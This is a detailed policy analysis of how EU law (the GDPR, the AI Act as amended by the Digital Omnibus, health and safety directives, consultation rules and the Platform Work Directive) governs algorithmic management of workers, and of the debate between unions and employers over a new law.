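The GDPR applies to all algorithmic management, whether or not the software contains AI, because all of it uses data about workers, as a Swedish union lawyer explains in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026).

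An employer needs a legal ground for processing the data. Consent is rarely a good one, because a worker who fears for her job can't freely refuse. The insurance company in the earlier example would probably argue that it has a legitimate interest in knowing how long claims take, and it would have to weigh that interest against the claims handler's own interests. It must also tell her what it collects and why, and collect no more than it needs.

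These tests require a lot of judgement. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for MEPs, Pape notes that it is open to interpretation whether and when the GDPR allows certain kinds of employee monitoring. In the Amazon case, France's data protection authority and its highest administrative court reached opposite conclusions about the same three measurements.

An employer has to assess the risks in writing before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities list systematic monitoring and workers' dependence on their employer as signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. The insurance company would therefore probably have to assess its program, but it would not have to publish the result.

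The GDPR also gives people a right not to face decisions made solely by a machine if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for employers to argue that a decision falls outside this rule because a supervisor clicked to approve it. The case concerned a bank loan, and the court held that the automated decision happened when a program produced the applicant's credit score, not when the bank's staff turned the loan down. OnLabor infers that an employer who approves an algorithm's suggestions for promotion without properly reviewing them may be breaking the law. The same could apply to the claims office, where the supervisor approved 60 flags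 in an hour.

The flag would still have to affect the claims handler seriously enough. Losing her job would count, and losing a large bonus probably would, but a message telling her to speed up probably would not.

In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the program had used the data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the claims handler lost her job because of an automated score, she could learn from such an explanation that the program doesn't count phone calls.

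Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states set more specific rules for employees' data. Employers and unions can do the same through collective agreements. But in a March 2023 case about livestreamed lessons in German schools, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such rules must add safeguards, not just repeat the GDPR. In December 2024 it ruled that a company's agreement with its works council can't lower the GDPR's standards.

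Under the GDPR, national data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and workers can also go to court. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each. Their algorithms had scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results, according to OnLabor. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic. All three are platform companies, but the GDPR also protects warehouse and office staff.

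The GDPR doesn't regulate the work itself. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or excessive pressure. If a warehouse operator tells its pickers that it counts their scans and expects 420 items an hour, deletes the data after a week and has a manager properly consider every dismissal, it could satisfy the GDPR even if meeting the target injures them.

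### The AI Act

The AI Act covers far fewer management tools. Under its definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives", how to produce results such as predictions or decisions, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

The insurance company's flat target of five claims an hour is a rule of that kind, so the act would apply only to the machine-learning version. An employer could therefore avoid the act by choosing the cruder and possibly less fair system.

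The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they are meant to hire, promote or dismiss workers, monitor or evaluate their performance, or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or traits. Software that gives the next parcel to the nearest free driver probably wouldn't be covered. A supplier can also argue that its system isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. But this exception excludes profiling, which includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so few scoring systems should qualify.

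The act places most of the duties on the supplier, which it calls the "provider". The supplier has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, make it accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. For employment systems, the supplier normally checks its own compliance. ETUC objects to this self-assessment and to the lack of a guaranteed role for labour inspectorates.

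The employer, or "deployer", has to follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign people with the competence and authority to oversee it. It also has to inform workers and their representatives before it starts using the system, but it does not have to consult them. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them if the employer based it on the output of a high-risk system. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but an ordinary warehouse would be exempt.

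It is not yet clear what proper oversight will require, according to OnLabor. For example, the act does not specify how long a supervisor should spend on each flag. An authority could reasonably conclude that one minute is too short, but it would have to argue this case by case. National market surveillance authorities will be able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties.

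### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

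The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the duties for AI systems that manage workers by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields affected.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a supplier who follows these standards complies with it. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

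The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a company that launches a program in November 2027 for scoring shop staff could sell identical copies to a supermarket chain in 2030, and neither company would have the high-risk duties. Under the original timetable, the exemption would have covered only systems launched before August 2026.

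How many employers this exemption helps depends on what counts as a significant change. Suppliers update most business software regularly, so many products may lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and the ban on inferring workers' emotions applies to both old and new systems.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. This could affect the supervisors who are supposed to notice when a score is wrong.

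In January 2026 ETUC complained that the Omnibus would abolish the public registration of AI systems whose suppliers consider them exempt from the high-risk category. The final law kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. Suppliers must still document why they think a system is exempt, and authorities can ask to see this documentation.

Another change could help workers by letting employers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check an AI system for bias when no other data would do. A call centre that suspected its software of misjudging certain accents could use such data to test it, under strict conditions, but isn't required to.

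Some critics of the Omnibus think it did not go far enough. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time instead of fixing this.

The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate part of the package. ETUC warned that these changes would let companies train AI on some sensitive data and automate important decisions that the companies deem necessary for a contract. The law adopted in July does not amend the GDPR, and searches found no sign that the EU had adopted the proposed GDPR changes by early December 2026. In mid-November, OnLabor still described the existing limits on automated decisions as in force.

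### Health and safety

The 1989 framework directive on health and safety is the EU law most relevant to Romani's complaints about injuries and stress. It obliges employers to protect workers' health in every aspect of their work, assess the risks and prevent them where possible. It covers risks of every kind, including psychosocial risks, though it does not mention them by name. In 2001 the Court of Justice ruled against Italy for requiring employers to assess only certain types of risk.

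The directive also requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with the aim of alleviating monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". That wording long predates Amazon's first warehouse, but it fits quite well the job of a warehouse picker whose scanner shows a target. Employers must also consult workers or their representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology, including in small firms.

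These duties are so general that a breach can be hard to prove. EU law limits workers' daily noise exposure to 87 decibels, so an inspector who measures an average of 90 at a worker's ear can show that the employer has broken the limit. There is no such limit for a target of 420 items an hour, so the inspector would have to show that the employer failed to assess the target properly or to reduce a risk it could have reduced.

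National labour inspectorates usually enforce these rules. The directive protects employees, so a courier who is genuinely self-employed can't rely on it.

### Information and consultation

The 2002 directive gives workers' representatives a right to be informed and consulted about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. ETUC argues that introducing AI to manage workers always has this effect. That is convincing when a program replaces a supervisor's monthly review with hourly scores, but less so when a scheduling tool gets a small update. Even a small update, though, can change which workers the software flags.

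Each member state chooses whether the directive applies to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. A packer at an independent warehouse with 45 staff may therefore have no rights under it. The employer must consult with a view to reaching an agreement, but can go ahead without one. National courts and authorities enforce the directive, and each state sets its own penalties.

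Some countries give workers much more power. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If they disagree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. German courts apply this to any technology capable of monitoring workers, whatever the employer's purpose, so it covers the insurance company's simple log as well as its machine-learning model. The main limitation is that a workplace only has a works council if the staff elect one, and many smaller firms have none.

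Spain gives workers' representatives information but no veto. Since 2021, Article 64 of its Workers' Statute has required companies in every sector to tell works councils about the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or dismissal. The AI Act doesn't require either country to repeal these laws, because it explicitly allows member states to protect workers better than it does.

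### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's most detailed rules on algorithmic management apply only to people who work through digital platforms. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems, have a person review significant decisions and let workers contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. If a platform controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

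Most of the rules on automated decisions also protect self-employed people. This is unusual in employment law, and it matters because platforms often treat their couriers and drivers as freelancers. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia the day before the deadline. Lithuania may have finished at the last moment, or the two counts may have used different criteria.

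Some of the other 23 states had made progress. Haász notes that Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. France was still drafting its law. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, had to urge the government to present a bill before the deadline.

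Unions have warned that some governments plan to use the directive's transposition to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The Commission has urged member states to transpose the directive fully, and can take those that don't to the Court of Justice. Until a country does so, a courier there can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, although national courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

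### The same warning for two workers

Suppose a courier who works through an app and a warehouse employee both get this message: "You were below target on three days this week. If this continues, you may lose your job." Software wrote and sent both messages without a manager looking at them. Both workers live in a country that has transposed the Platform Work Directive and added no rules of its own.

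Under the GDPR, both can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. Their other rights differ.

| Right | Courier | Warehouse employee |
|---|---|---|
| To know how the system works | Yes, including the main criteria it uses | Information about her data now; notice of high-risk AI from December 2027 |
| To an explanation of the warning | Yes, probably | Only if the warning affects her seriously and either no person was involved or, from December 2027, it came from high-risk AI |
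| To a review | Yes, with a written reply within two weeks | Only if the warning affects her seriously and no person was involved |
| To have a person decide on dismissal | Yes | Generally yes, under the GDPR |
| To protection from health risks | Yes, if she is an employee; the platform must assess the risks of its software and avoid undue pressure | Yes, under the general duty to assess all risks |
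| To consultation through representatives | Yes, if she is an employee, on introducing the software or changing it substantially | On substantial changes to work organisation, in larger firms, and on the health effects of new technology |

The courier's main advantage is that she does not have to show the software acted alone. If a manager had read both warnings properly before they went out, the warehouse employee would probably lose her right to a review under the GDPR, but the courier would keep hers because the directive also covers decisions that software merely supports. The warehouse employee may also fail to show that a warning is serious enough to qualify for a review, since she has not lost anything yet.

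This supports ETUC's argument that platform workers may now have stronger safeguards than others who are equally subject to algorithmic management. But the warehouse employee still has other protections that a self-employed courier may lack. In most EU countries her employer needs a valid reason to dismiss her, and she usually has sick pay.

The comparison also depends on the country. In December 2026, Germany had not yet transposed the directive that would cover couriers, but warehouse employees there with a works council could already have had a say in whether their company introduced the software.

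### Is the framework comprehensive?

The Commission's consultation document described the AI Act and the GDPR as a "comprehensive framework for regulating digital technologies in the workplace", a description that ETUC rejects. It is defensible in one sense, because the GDPR restricts how employers can use practically every program that manages people. But the two laws do little about Romani's main concerns, which were the effects of such programs on the pace of work, health and workers' influence. According to ETUC, the Commission itself acknowledges that the laws only partially cover algorithmic management.

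EU law leaves several gaps. Workers outside platforms have no general right to human review of a decision that software strongly influenced but did not make alone. The AI Act does not cover fixed-rule software, however harsh the targets it sets. No EU law gives employees in conventional jobs a say in the design of the software used to manage them, beyond consultation that the employer can ignore. ETUC also complains, correctly, that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR addresses the loss of skills or jobs to AI, though that gap has little to do with surveillance or stress.

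Other rules don't apply yet, including the AI Act's duties on notice and human oversight and, in most of the EU, the Platform Work Directive. When Romani called the framework "insufficient" in April 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply that August. The EU then postponed them, so his description became more accurate than when he gave it.

A third group of rules already applies, but employers may not be following them. Under the GDPR, anyone can demand access to their personal data, yet few workers in the 2024 Eurobarometer said their employer had given them access, though some of the others may never have asked. Authorities have announced no fines under the ban on emotion recognition at work. The 1989 directive already requires employers to assess the risks of a punishing work target. More inspectors might help workers with problems like these sooner than a new law would.

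ETUC goes too far when it writes that workers' protection against the negative effects of AI is "not enforceable at all". The fines in Hungary, France and Italy and the Amsterdam ruling against Uber show that authorities and courts can act against automated management under the GDPR, though a court reduced the French fine.

Some of ETUC's evidence for a gap in the law is also weak. It cites four cases from outside algorithmic management, including a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud that contributed to false accusations against around 26,000 parents between 2012 and 2019. The Dutch case shows how much harm officials can do by treating a program's output as decisive. But it involved a tax authority and the public, not an employer and its staff, and most of it happened before the GDPR applied. Another of the four took place in Serbia, which is not in the EU.

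ETUC argued against changing the AI Act and the GDPR before the EU had properly implemented and evaluated them, and an opponent could use the same argument against a new law now. Waiting would be reasonable for judging how well human oversight works under the AI Act, which nobody can know before 2028 at the earliest. But it would not help the claims handler with the flat target of five claims an hour, because the act will not cover her employer's program even then.

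## What would ETUC's demands change, and why do employers object?

ETUC's demands would mostly give ordinary employees the rights over management software that the Platform Work Directive gives couriers. The biggest changes would be compulsory consultation whenever an employer introduces or updates such software, and a ban on recording many more kinds of information. Employers object that ten EU laws already cover the subject and that another would burden small firms without making anyone healthier. They are right that some of the proposed wording is too broad. But they have offered little evidence about costs, and the example of Belgium does not support their argument.

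### What the Parliament asked for

The closest thing to an outline of such a law is the resolution that the Parliament adopted on 17 December 2025, by 451 votes to 45 with 153 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. MEPs asked for rules covering every worker and employer in the EU. They used the Platform Work Directive's definition of algorithmic management, which covers automated systems that monitor workers or that make or support decisions about them. The new rules would therefore cover the claims handler's flat target, which falls outside the AI Act.

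The centre-right European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, won an amendment that removed the word "legislative" from the request for a proposal, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a 'proposal'* reports. The change gives the Commission a weak excuse to do less, because MEPs based their request on a treaty article that the EU uses for directives on working conditions, and guidance could not create the rights and prohibitions they listed.

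They also wanted the Commission to assess the likely effects first, including those on competitiveness and small firms. The European Parliamentary Research Service had already produced a study subtitled "Cost of non-Europe", the Parliament's term for what people and businesses lose when the EU does not act. The study found gaps in current law, and its options included a non-binding recommendation and amendments to existing rules, according to MLex's *Tighter rules on workplace AI needed, European Parliament study says* (2025).

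The study's forecast that management software will soon affect over half of EU workers is about exposure, which is not the same as cost.

### Human in command

ETUC wants workers to have the right "to challenge and overturn automated decisions", in the words of the statement industriAll Europe published. At present, employees have a right to human review only if software alone made a decision that seriously affects them. In its January 2026 reply to the Commission's consultation, ETUC asked that reviews also cover significant decisions that software only supported.

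MEPs want much the same. Workers could demand an explanation of any decision about their tasks, evaluation, hours, pay or discipline that software had substantially influenced, and ask for a review if they thought the decision infringed their rights. A person would always have to decide on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and disciplinary action. Staff overseeing the software would need the authority to override it. In its reply, ETUC asks for both a right to "check and revise" decisions and a right to request human review, so it is unclear whether the worker or the reviewer would make the final decision.

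In the claims office, the main effect would be on the supervisor's time. She now approves 60 flags in an hour. Spending ten minutes on each would take her ten hours. If she reviewed only the flags that handlers contested, and they contested six, it would take her one hour.

Pannini and Benassi's interviews suggest that reviews would make workers feel better about the software, since call-centre staff disliked it less where they could easily challenge a score. The interviews don't show how many wrong scores a review would catch. A review also can't fix an unreasonable target. If a picker with a target of 420 items an hour contested a score of 380, the reviewer might find only that the software had counted correctly.

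ETUC wants equal protection in every sector and calls the Platform Work Directive a "blueprint". BusinessEurope (2026), in its own January reply, objects to using the directive as a model because it is "over-prescriptive" and the EU designed it for a very specific type of company. It also argues that algorithmic management is already part of how companies work, so new rules would disrupt well-established processes.

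The resolution cites an OECD survey in which 60% of managers believed the software improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had concerns about it. According to the OECD, their most common concern was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

ETUC also wants to ban the use of algorithmic systems for dismissals, disciplinary measures and performance-based sanctions. MEPs did not ask for this ban. Read literally, it would stop a warehouse from using scanner records to discipline a picker who faked scans.

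### Transparency

Under the Parliament's plan, an employer would have to tell workers in writing, by their first day, which decisions its software makes or supports, what data it collects, how it affects their working conditions and who oversees it. Job applicants would get information about automated decisions when they applied. The GDPR already requires some of this, and the AI Act will require notice of high-risk AI from December 2027. The main new requirement would be a plain explanation of how every management system affects the job, even if the system only applies a fixed rule.

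The insurance company would probably have to tell the claims handler that its program flags anyone below 80% of the target. ETUC wants employers to go further and give workers' representatives full documentation of the decision logic, data sources and performance criteria.

Employers can explain software only if they understand it, and 27% of the managers in the OECD survey worried that they could not follow its logic. According to CEC European Managers, Marc Angel, an MEP who chairs the Parliament's monitoring group on the Platform Work Directive, warned at the April meeting that transparency could become ineffective if people cannot trace decisions in practice.

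Workers could also use the information to cheat. A claims handler who learns that only closed claims count might close difficult ones too early. That risk gives employers a reason to keep the measure secret, but an equally strong reason to choose a better one.

Employers mainly complain of duplication. Before the vote, business associations and large employers jointly warned that a law "risks duplication and incoherence", as MLex's *Business groups urge EU lawmakers to reject call to regulate AI* (2025) reports. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, also urged MEPs to reject the text.

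BusinessEurope would prefer a tool that brings the existing requirements together, and it lists ten EU laws the tool should cover. The list is awkward for its case, because employers who need a tool to find their duties in ten laws do not have a simple system. But an eleventh law would simplify the system only if it replaced parts of the others. MEPs asked the Commission to avoid overlap but did not say which existing duties to remove.

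### Collective rights

Under the 2002 directive, an employer can avoid consultation by arguing that new software is not a substantial change. MEPs would count any new system or update as substantial if it directly affected pay, evaluation, working arrangements, tasks or hours. The employer would have to discuss its effects with workers' representatives, including those on workload, health and bias, but would not need their agreement. Because MEPs built this rule on the 2002 directive, the directive's exemptions for smaller firms would presumably remain.

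ETUC wants employers to pay for outside experts to advise unions and workers' representatives. Its confederal secretary Tea Jarc told Euronews in October 2025 that many unions lack the expertise or capacity to deal with algorithmic management. Without help, they might have a right to comment on software they can't assess. MEPs included expert assistance among the subjects for consultation, but did not say who should pay for it.

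Software updates could burden employers more than new systems. If a supplier changed its scheduling software every month, an employer might have to hold 12 consultations a year. A framework agreement could reduce this burden. At a German telecoms company, for example, management agreed to consult the works council before buying new technology and to outline its digital plans for the next two years.

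The most relevant test of consultation is an OECD laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025), used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how it should operate and agreed on a design that they believed would improve workers' jobs while preserving the firm's productivity gains.

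Aloisi and De Stefano's article lists this among its key insights as a finding that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". That is too strong, because the participants were judging a simulation, and nobody tested the agreed design in a factory to measure output and stress. Milanez recommends repeating the method with more participants, sectors and countries.

German works councils can block monitoring technology, so managers there have a strong reason to compromise. Managers elsewhere might not compromise if they can consult workers and then install the original version anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the German system than for the weaker right to consultation that MEPs requested.

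Surveys have found results similar to the experiment's. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, an OECD report on manufacturing and finance in seven countries, found that workers had better outcomes where employers consulted them and provided training. But employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

The effect of consultation also depends on who is consulted. In the OECD's later employer survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but they mostly meant managers, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD.

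BusinessEurope prefers voluntary agreements suited to each company or sector, and says that binding law on social dialogue ignores employers' and unions' freedom to make their own arrangements. ETUC replies that there are still very few agreements on AI because employers are reluctant to negotiate. Aloisi and De Stefano think consultation is too weak and want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of the software.

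Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute, who took part in a German study of AI and works councils, accepts that consultation sometimes delays a system's introduction but considers the time well spent, according to heise's *AI Turbo in Operation*.

### A ban on intrusive practices

ETUC wants to stop employers from processing psychological data or personal data unrelated to work. The Parliament's longer list would ban employers from processing data on workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states, their biometric data and, with narrow exceptions, their private communications. It would also ban tracking workers off duty and using data to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union.

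A ban would give workers a much clearer rule than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, a company that tracks a warehouse worker's phone on Sundays can try to argue that it has a legitimate interest in doing so. Under a ban, the worker would only have to show that the tracking happened.

But some of the Parliament's wording goes well beyond surveillance. A ban on processing workers' biometric data could cover a fingerprint lock on a medicine cupboard. The ban would also cover every special category of data in the GDPR, including health. If it applied to scheduling software, the software might not be allowed to record that a pregnant worker shouldn't do night shifts. It could also stop a call centre from using data on ethnic origin to check whether its software misjudges certain accents, a use the revised AI Act allows under strict conditions.

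BusinessEurope argues that AI can reduce risks to health and safety and make it cheaper to adapt jobs for people with disabilities. MEPs agree that it can, but their list of banned types of data has no general exception for such uses. For example, a worker who controls her computer with her eyes could need software that processes biometric data. The Commission could solve most of these problems by banning particular uses of data, such as scoring and discipline, instead of whole types of data.

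ETUC answers that narrow bans create grey areas, because it is hard to distinguish the biometric recognition that the AI Act allows from emotion recognition. This difficulty for inspectors is a reason to accept a ban that is somewhat too broad, but not one so broad that it covers sick notes.

### Risk assessment and accountability

ETUC's demand for risk assessments would change the law the least, because the 1989 directive already requires employers to assess every risk to health. The new law would explicitly require them to check for accidents, psychosocial risks, physical strain and undue pressure from management software. MEPs want employers to do this with workers' representatives. ETUC wants every employer that uses such software to carry out a broader assessment, which also covers equality and employment rights, before introducing a system and regularly afterwards.

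Employers and unions are closer on psychosocial risks than their public statements suggest. BusinessEurope supports revising another health and safety directive to clarify that the duty to assess risks covers psychosocial and physical strain, but it thinks technical guidelines should deal with any remaining problems. ETUC calls this kind of revision "patchy" and wants a separate law on psychosocial risks.

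An assessment protects workers only if the employer acts on it. Amazon, for instance, never made Project Elderwand's limit on pickers' movements a rule. MEPs would require employers to take "mitigating actions where appropriate", a phrase open to dispute. Aloisi and De Stefano would add a duty to suspend harmful systems.

Enforcement would also need inspectors. ETUC cites Commission figures for 2023 that range from 0.23 labour inspectors per 10,000 employed people in Ireland to 3.08 in Luxembourg. At least 13 member states had fewer than the one per 10,000 that the ILO recommends. MEPs asked for inspectorates to have adequate resources and technical expertise, but national governments would have to provide the money.

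ETUC wants the Commission to revive its proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw. In its March 2025 resolution, ETUC warned that without clear rules, workers who operate AI systems could even be blamed. MEPs wanted compensation for workers if a review found that a decision had infringed their rights, and access to evidence for those who went to court, but they did not ask the Commission to revive the directive.

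### Existing law and national flexibility

BusinessEurope's broadest objection is that EU law is already comprehensive, so the EU should help employers follow it and make sure that authorities enforce it. This is persuasive for risk assessments and emotion recognition from voices, but it does not address the complaint about gaps in employees' right to a review.

BusinessEurope also says that red tape holds back European companies. It cites the Draghi report's count of about 13,000 EU laws between 2019 and mid-2024, against roughly 3,000 in the US. But a minor technical regulation counts as much in that total as the AI Act, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the rules cost companies.

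Both sides quote the same Eurobarometer survey on AI at work. BusinessEurope cites the 62% of Europeans who view robots and AI at work positively, while ETUC cites the 77% who want workers or their representatives involved in designing workplace technology. These results are compatible, and if both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 39% hold both opinions.

At the April meeting, BusinessEurope asked for member states to be free to adapt the rules to their own circumstances. Under a directive, states could choose how to apply the rules and could give workers more protection than the minimum, but not less. MEPs also wanted to let states implement the rules through collective agreements.

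Whether that is a good trade depends on the country. The JRC's researchers linked the software to worse jobs mainly in Central and Eastern member states, so an employer in a Western country could reasonably conclude that its workers do not need a new law. A union in Poland could use the same finding to argue for an EU minimum, because workers there seem to have less protection from other sources.

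### What it would cost small firms

The resolution notes that 64% of small and mid-sized firms consider regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens their biggest problem. But neither BusinessEurope's section on AI nor the employers' later statement on psychosocial risks estimates what a law would cost. In a letter of 29 June 2026, BusinessEurope announced that it had commissioned the consultancy Ecorys to study the burdens of EU social legislation "from an employer's perspective". Such a study can measure the cost of existing laws, but the cost of a law on algorithmic management would depend on its text, which did not exist.

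Small firms worry because they would have fewer workers over whom to spread the same cost. If an assessment and the written information for staff took 40 hours of work at €35 an hour, the total would be €1,400. That is €1 per worker for a warehouse with 1,400 workers and €140 per worker for a shop with ten.

If the supplier prepared most of the paperwork once for all its customers and the shop spent only five hours adapting it, the cost would fall to €17.50 per worker. A bakery whose manager writes the rota by hand would pay nothing.

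MEPs wanted the burden on employers to reflect their size and the level of risk. ETUC would not exempt any employer from its proposed impact assessment. Exempting all small and mid-sized firms would cover 99% of EU businesses. But a shorter assessment for a ten-person shop that uses scheduling software seems a sensible compromise.

### The employers' statement on psychosocial risks

On the day Romani spoke, BusinessEurope also urged MEPs to reject the legislative part of Ceulemans's draft report on psychosocial risks, according to Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope calls on European Parliament to reject legislation on stress at work*. Employers' organisations, including the banks' federation EBF, repeated the request on 12 June 2026 in the *Joint statement on psychosocial risks in the workplace* from EuroCommerce, which represents retailers and wholesalers.

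The signatories support the aim of protecting mental health but think a directive is the wrong way to pursue it. They argue that employers and workers share responsibility, that people react differently to the same situation, and that small firms without legal or HR departments would struggle with action plans and reports. They also say there is no accepted scientific method for setting thresholds for psychosocial risks or for proving objectively that a feature of a person's work caused their illness.

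Nobody can set a limit for stress as the EU does for noise. But the signatories also say that the 1989 directive already deals adequately with psychosocial risks. If a link between work and illness is too uncertain for a new law, it will also be hard to prove that an employer has broken the existing directive.

Employers object especially to a legal presumption that would shift the burden of proof to them. The burden of proof matters to both sides because, in the earlier stress calculation, software caused about 21 of the 91 cases among the workers it managed.

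Each of the 91 workers could therefore show only a 23% chance that the software had caused their stress. If a court required more than 50%, all of them would lose, including the 21 whom the software had harmed. If the law presumed that the software was the cause and the employer could not prove otherwise, all 91 would win, including the 70 who would have been stressed anyway. Better evidence about individual workplaces would help, but when it is missing, the burden of proof determines who pays.

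The employment committee nonetheless backed a law in September, as CDE Almería's *MEPs want a new law to protect workers’ mental and physical health* (2026) reports.

### Belgium's burnout

BusinessEurope told the April meeting that Belgium combines extensive regulation with "some of the highest burnout levels in the European Union", according to CEC European Managers. The remarks CEC quoted include no figures. The joint statement makes a similar claim about "certain Member States", also without figures.

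The claim is hard to check because countries define and record burnout differently. In EU-OSHA's 2025 survey, which asked more broadly about stress, depression and anxiety, Greece had the highest figure, not Belgium. Denmark, which has had detailed rules on the psychosocial working environment since 2020, was well below the EU average. An advocate of regulation could cite Denmark, as BusinessEurope cited Belgium, but a single country's figure proves little about whether regulation works.

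Even if Belgian burnout is very high, the law may have reduced it. If 13% of Belgian workers had burnout but 15% would have had it without the law, the law would have prevented more than one case in eight. Belgium would still look worse than a neighbour with no such law and a rate of 10%. Countries with a serious problem may also be more likely to legislate, and a law that gives workers somewhere to report burnout can raise the recorded figures.

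A fair test would compare the burnout trend in Belgium before and after it tightened its rules with the trend in similar countries that did not. It would also have to separate the effect of the law from that of Belgium's other measures, such as the pilot projects and toolkits covered in the annexes to *Psychosocial risk prevention*, EU-OSHA's report on the country's approach. If high burnout proved that Belgium's laws had failed, it would also prove that these softer measures had failed, which are the kind employers recommend instead of a directive.

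BusinessEurope is correct in its more modest point that more regulation does not automatically produce better results. But Belgium's experience with rules on psychosocial risks does not show whether ETUC's proposals on software, such as a right to have a person review an automated score, would work.

### ETUC's four cases

ETUC's evidence has a similar weakness. In its January reply, ETUC calls four national cases "strong evidence" for a law, but none of them is about an employer using software to monitor or score its own staff.

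In the UK, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to assign A-level grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results and marked down many students, particularly those from disadvantaged backgrounds. It was withdrawn after a public outcry. The Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud used indicators such as nationality. In France, the tax authorities used AI to find undeclared swimming pools in satellite images. Serbia automated decisions on welfare, and thousands of people lost benefits without a proper individual assessment.

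Three of these cases do involve workers, though not as the people being scored. British teachers could not meaningfully correct the grades, French land surveyors had little say in a system that took over part of their work, and Serbian social workers could not overrule the program. They support ETUC's argument that people who understand a decision should be able to change it, but they don't show how often employers' software leads to unfair treatment of workers or whether a right to review would help.

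ETUC calls the four cases "structurally similar" to situations at work. The comparison is reasonable for a supervisor who approves whatever the program recommends, but weak for work pace or constant monitoring, which none of the cases concerns.

Budapest Bank would have been a better example, because it used its emotion analysis to rate its own staff. But employers could reply that the bank was fined under an existing law.

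## Will the EU pass a law on AI at work?

The EU will probably pass a law on AI at work, but not soon. In early December 2026 the European Commission had not yet published its proposal for the Quality Jobs Act. The proposal was due on 15 December, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). The Parliament has already voted by wide margins for laws on algorithmic management and psychosocial risks. It is less clear how much of this the Commission will propose and whether enough national governments will accept it. If recent employment laws are a guide, workers would get new rights in about 2031.

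### From a roadmap to an act

In her political guidelines for 2024–2029, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen at first promised only a "quality jobs roadmap", which Pape describes as non-legislative. The Commission discussed it with around 200 organisations in the spring of 2025. That September, with the roadmap still unfinished, von der Leyen called it a preparatory step towards a Quality Jobs Act, according to the European Parliament's *Quality jobs roadmap*.

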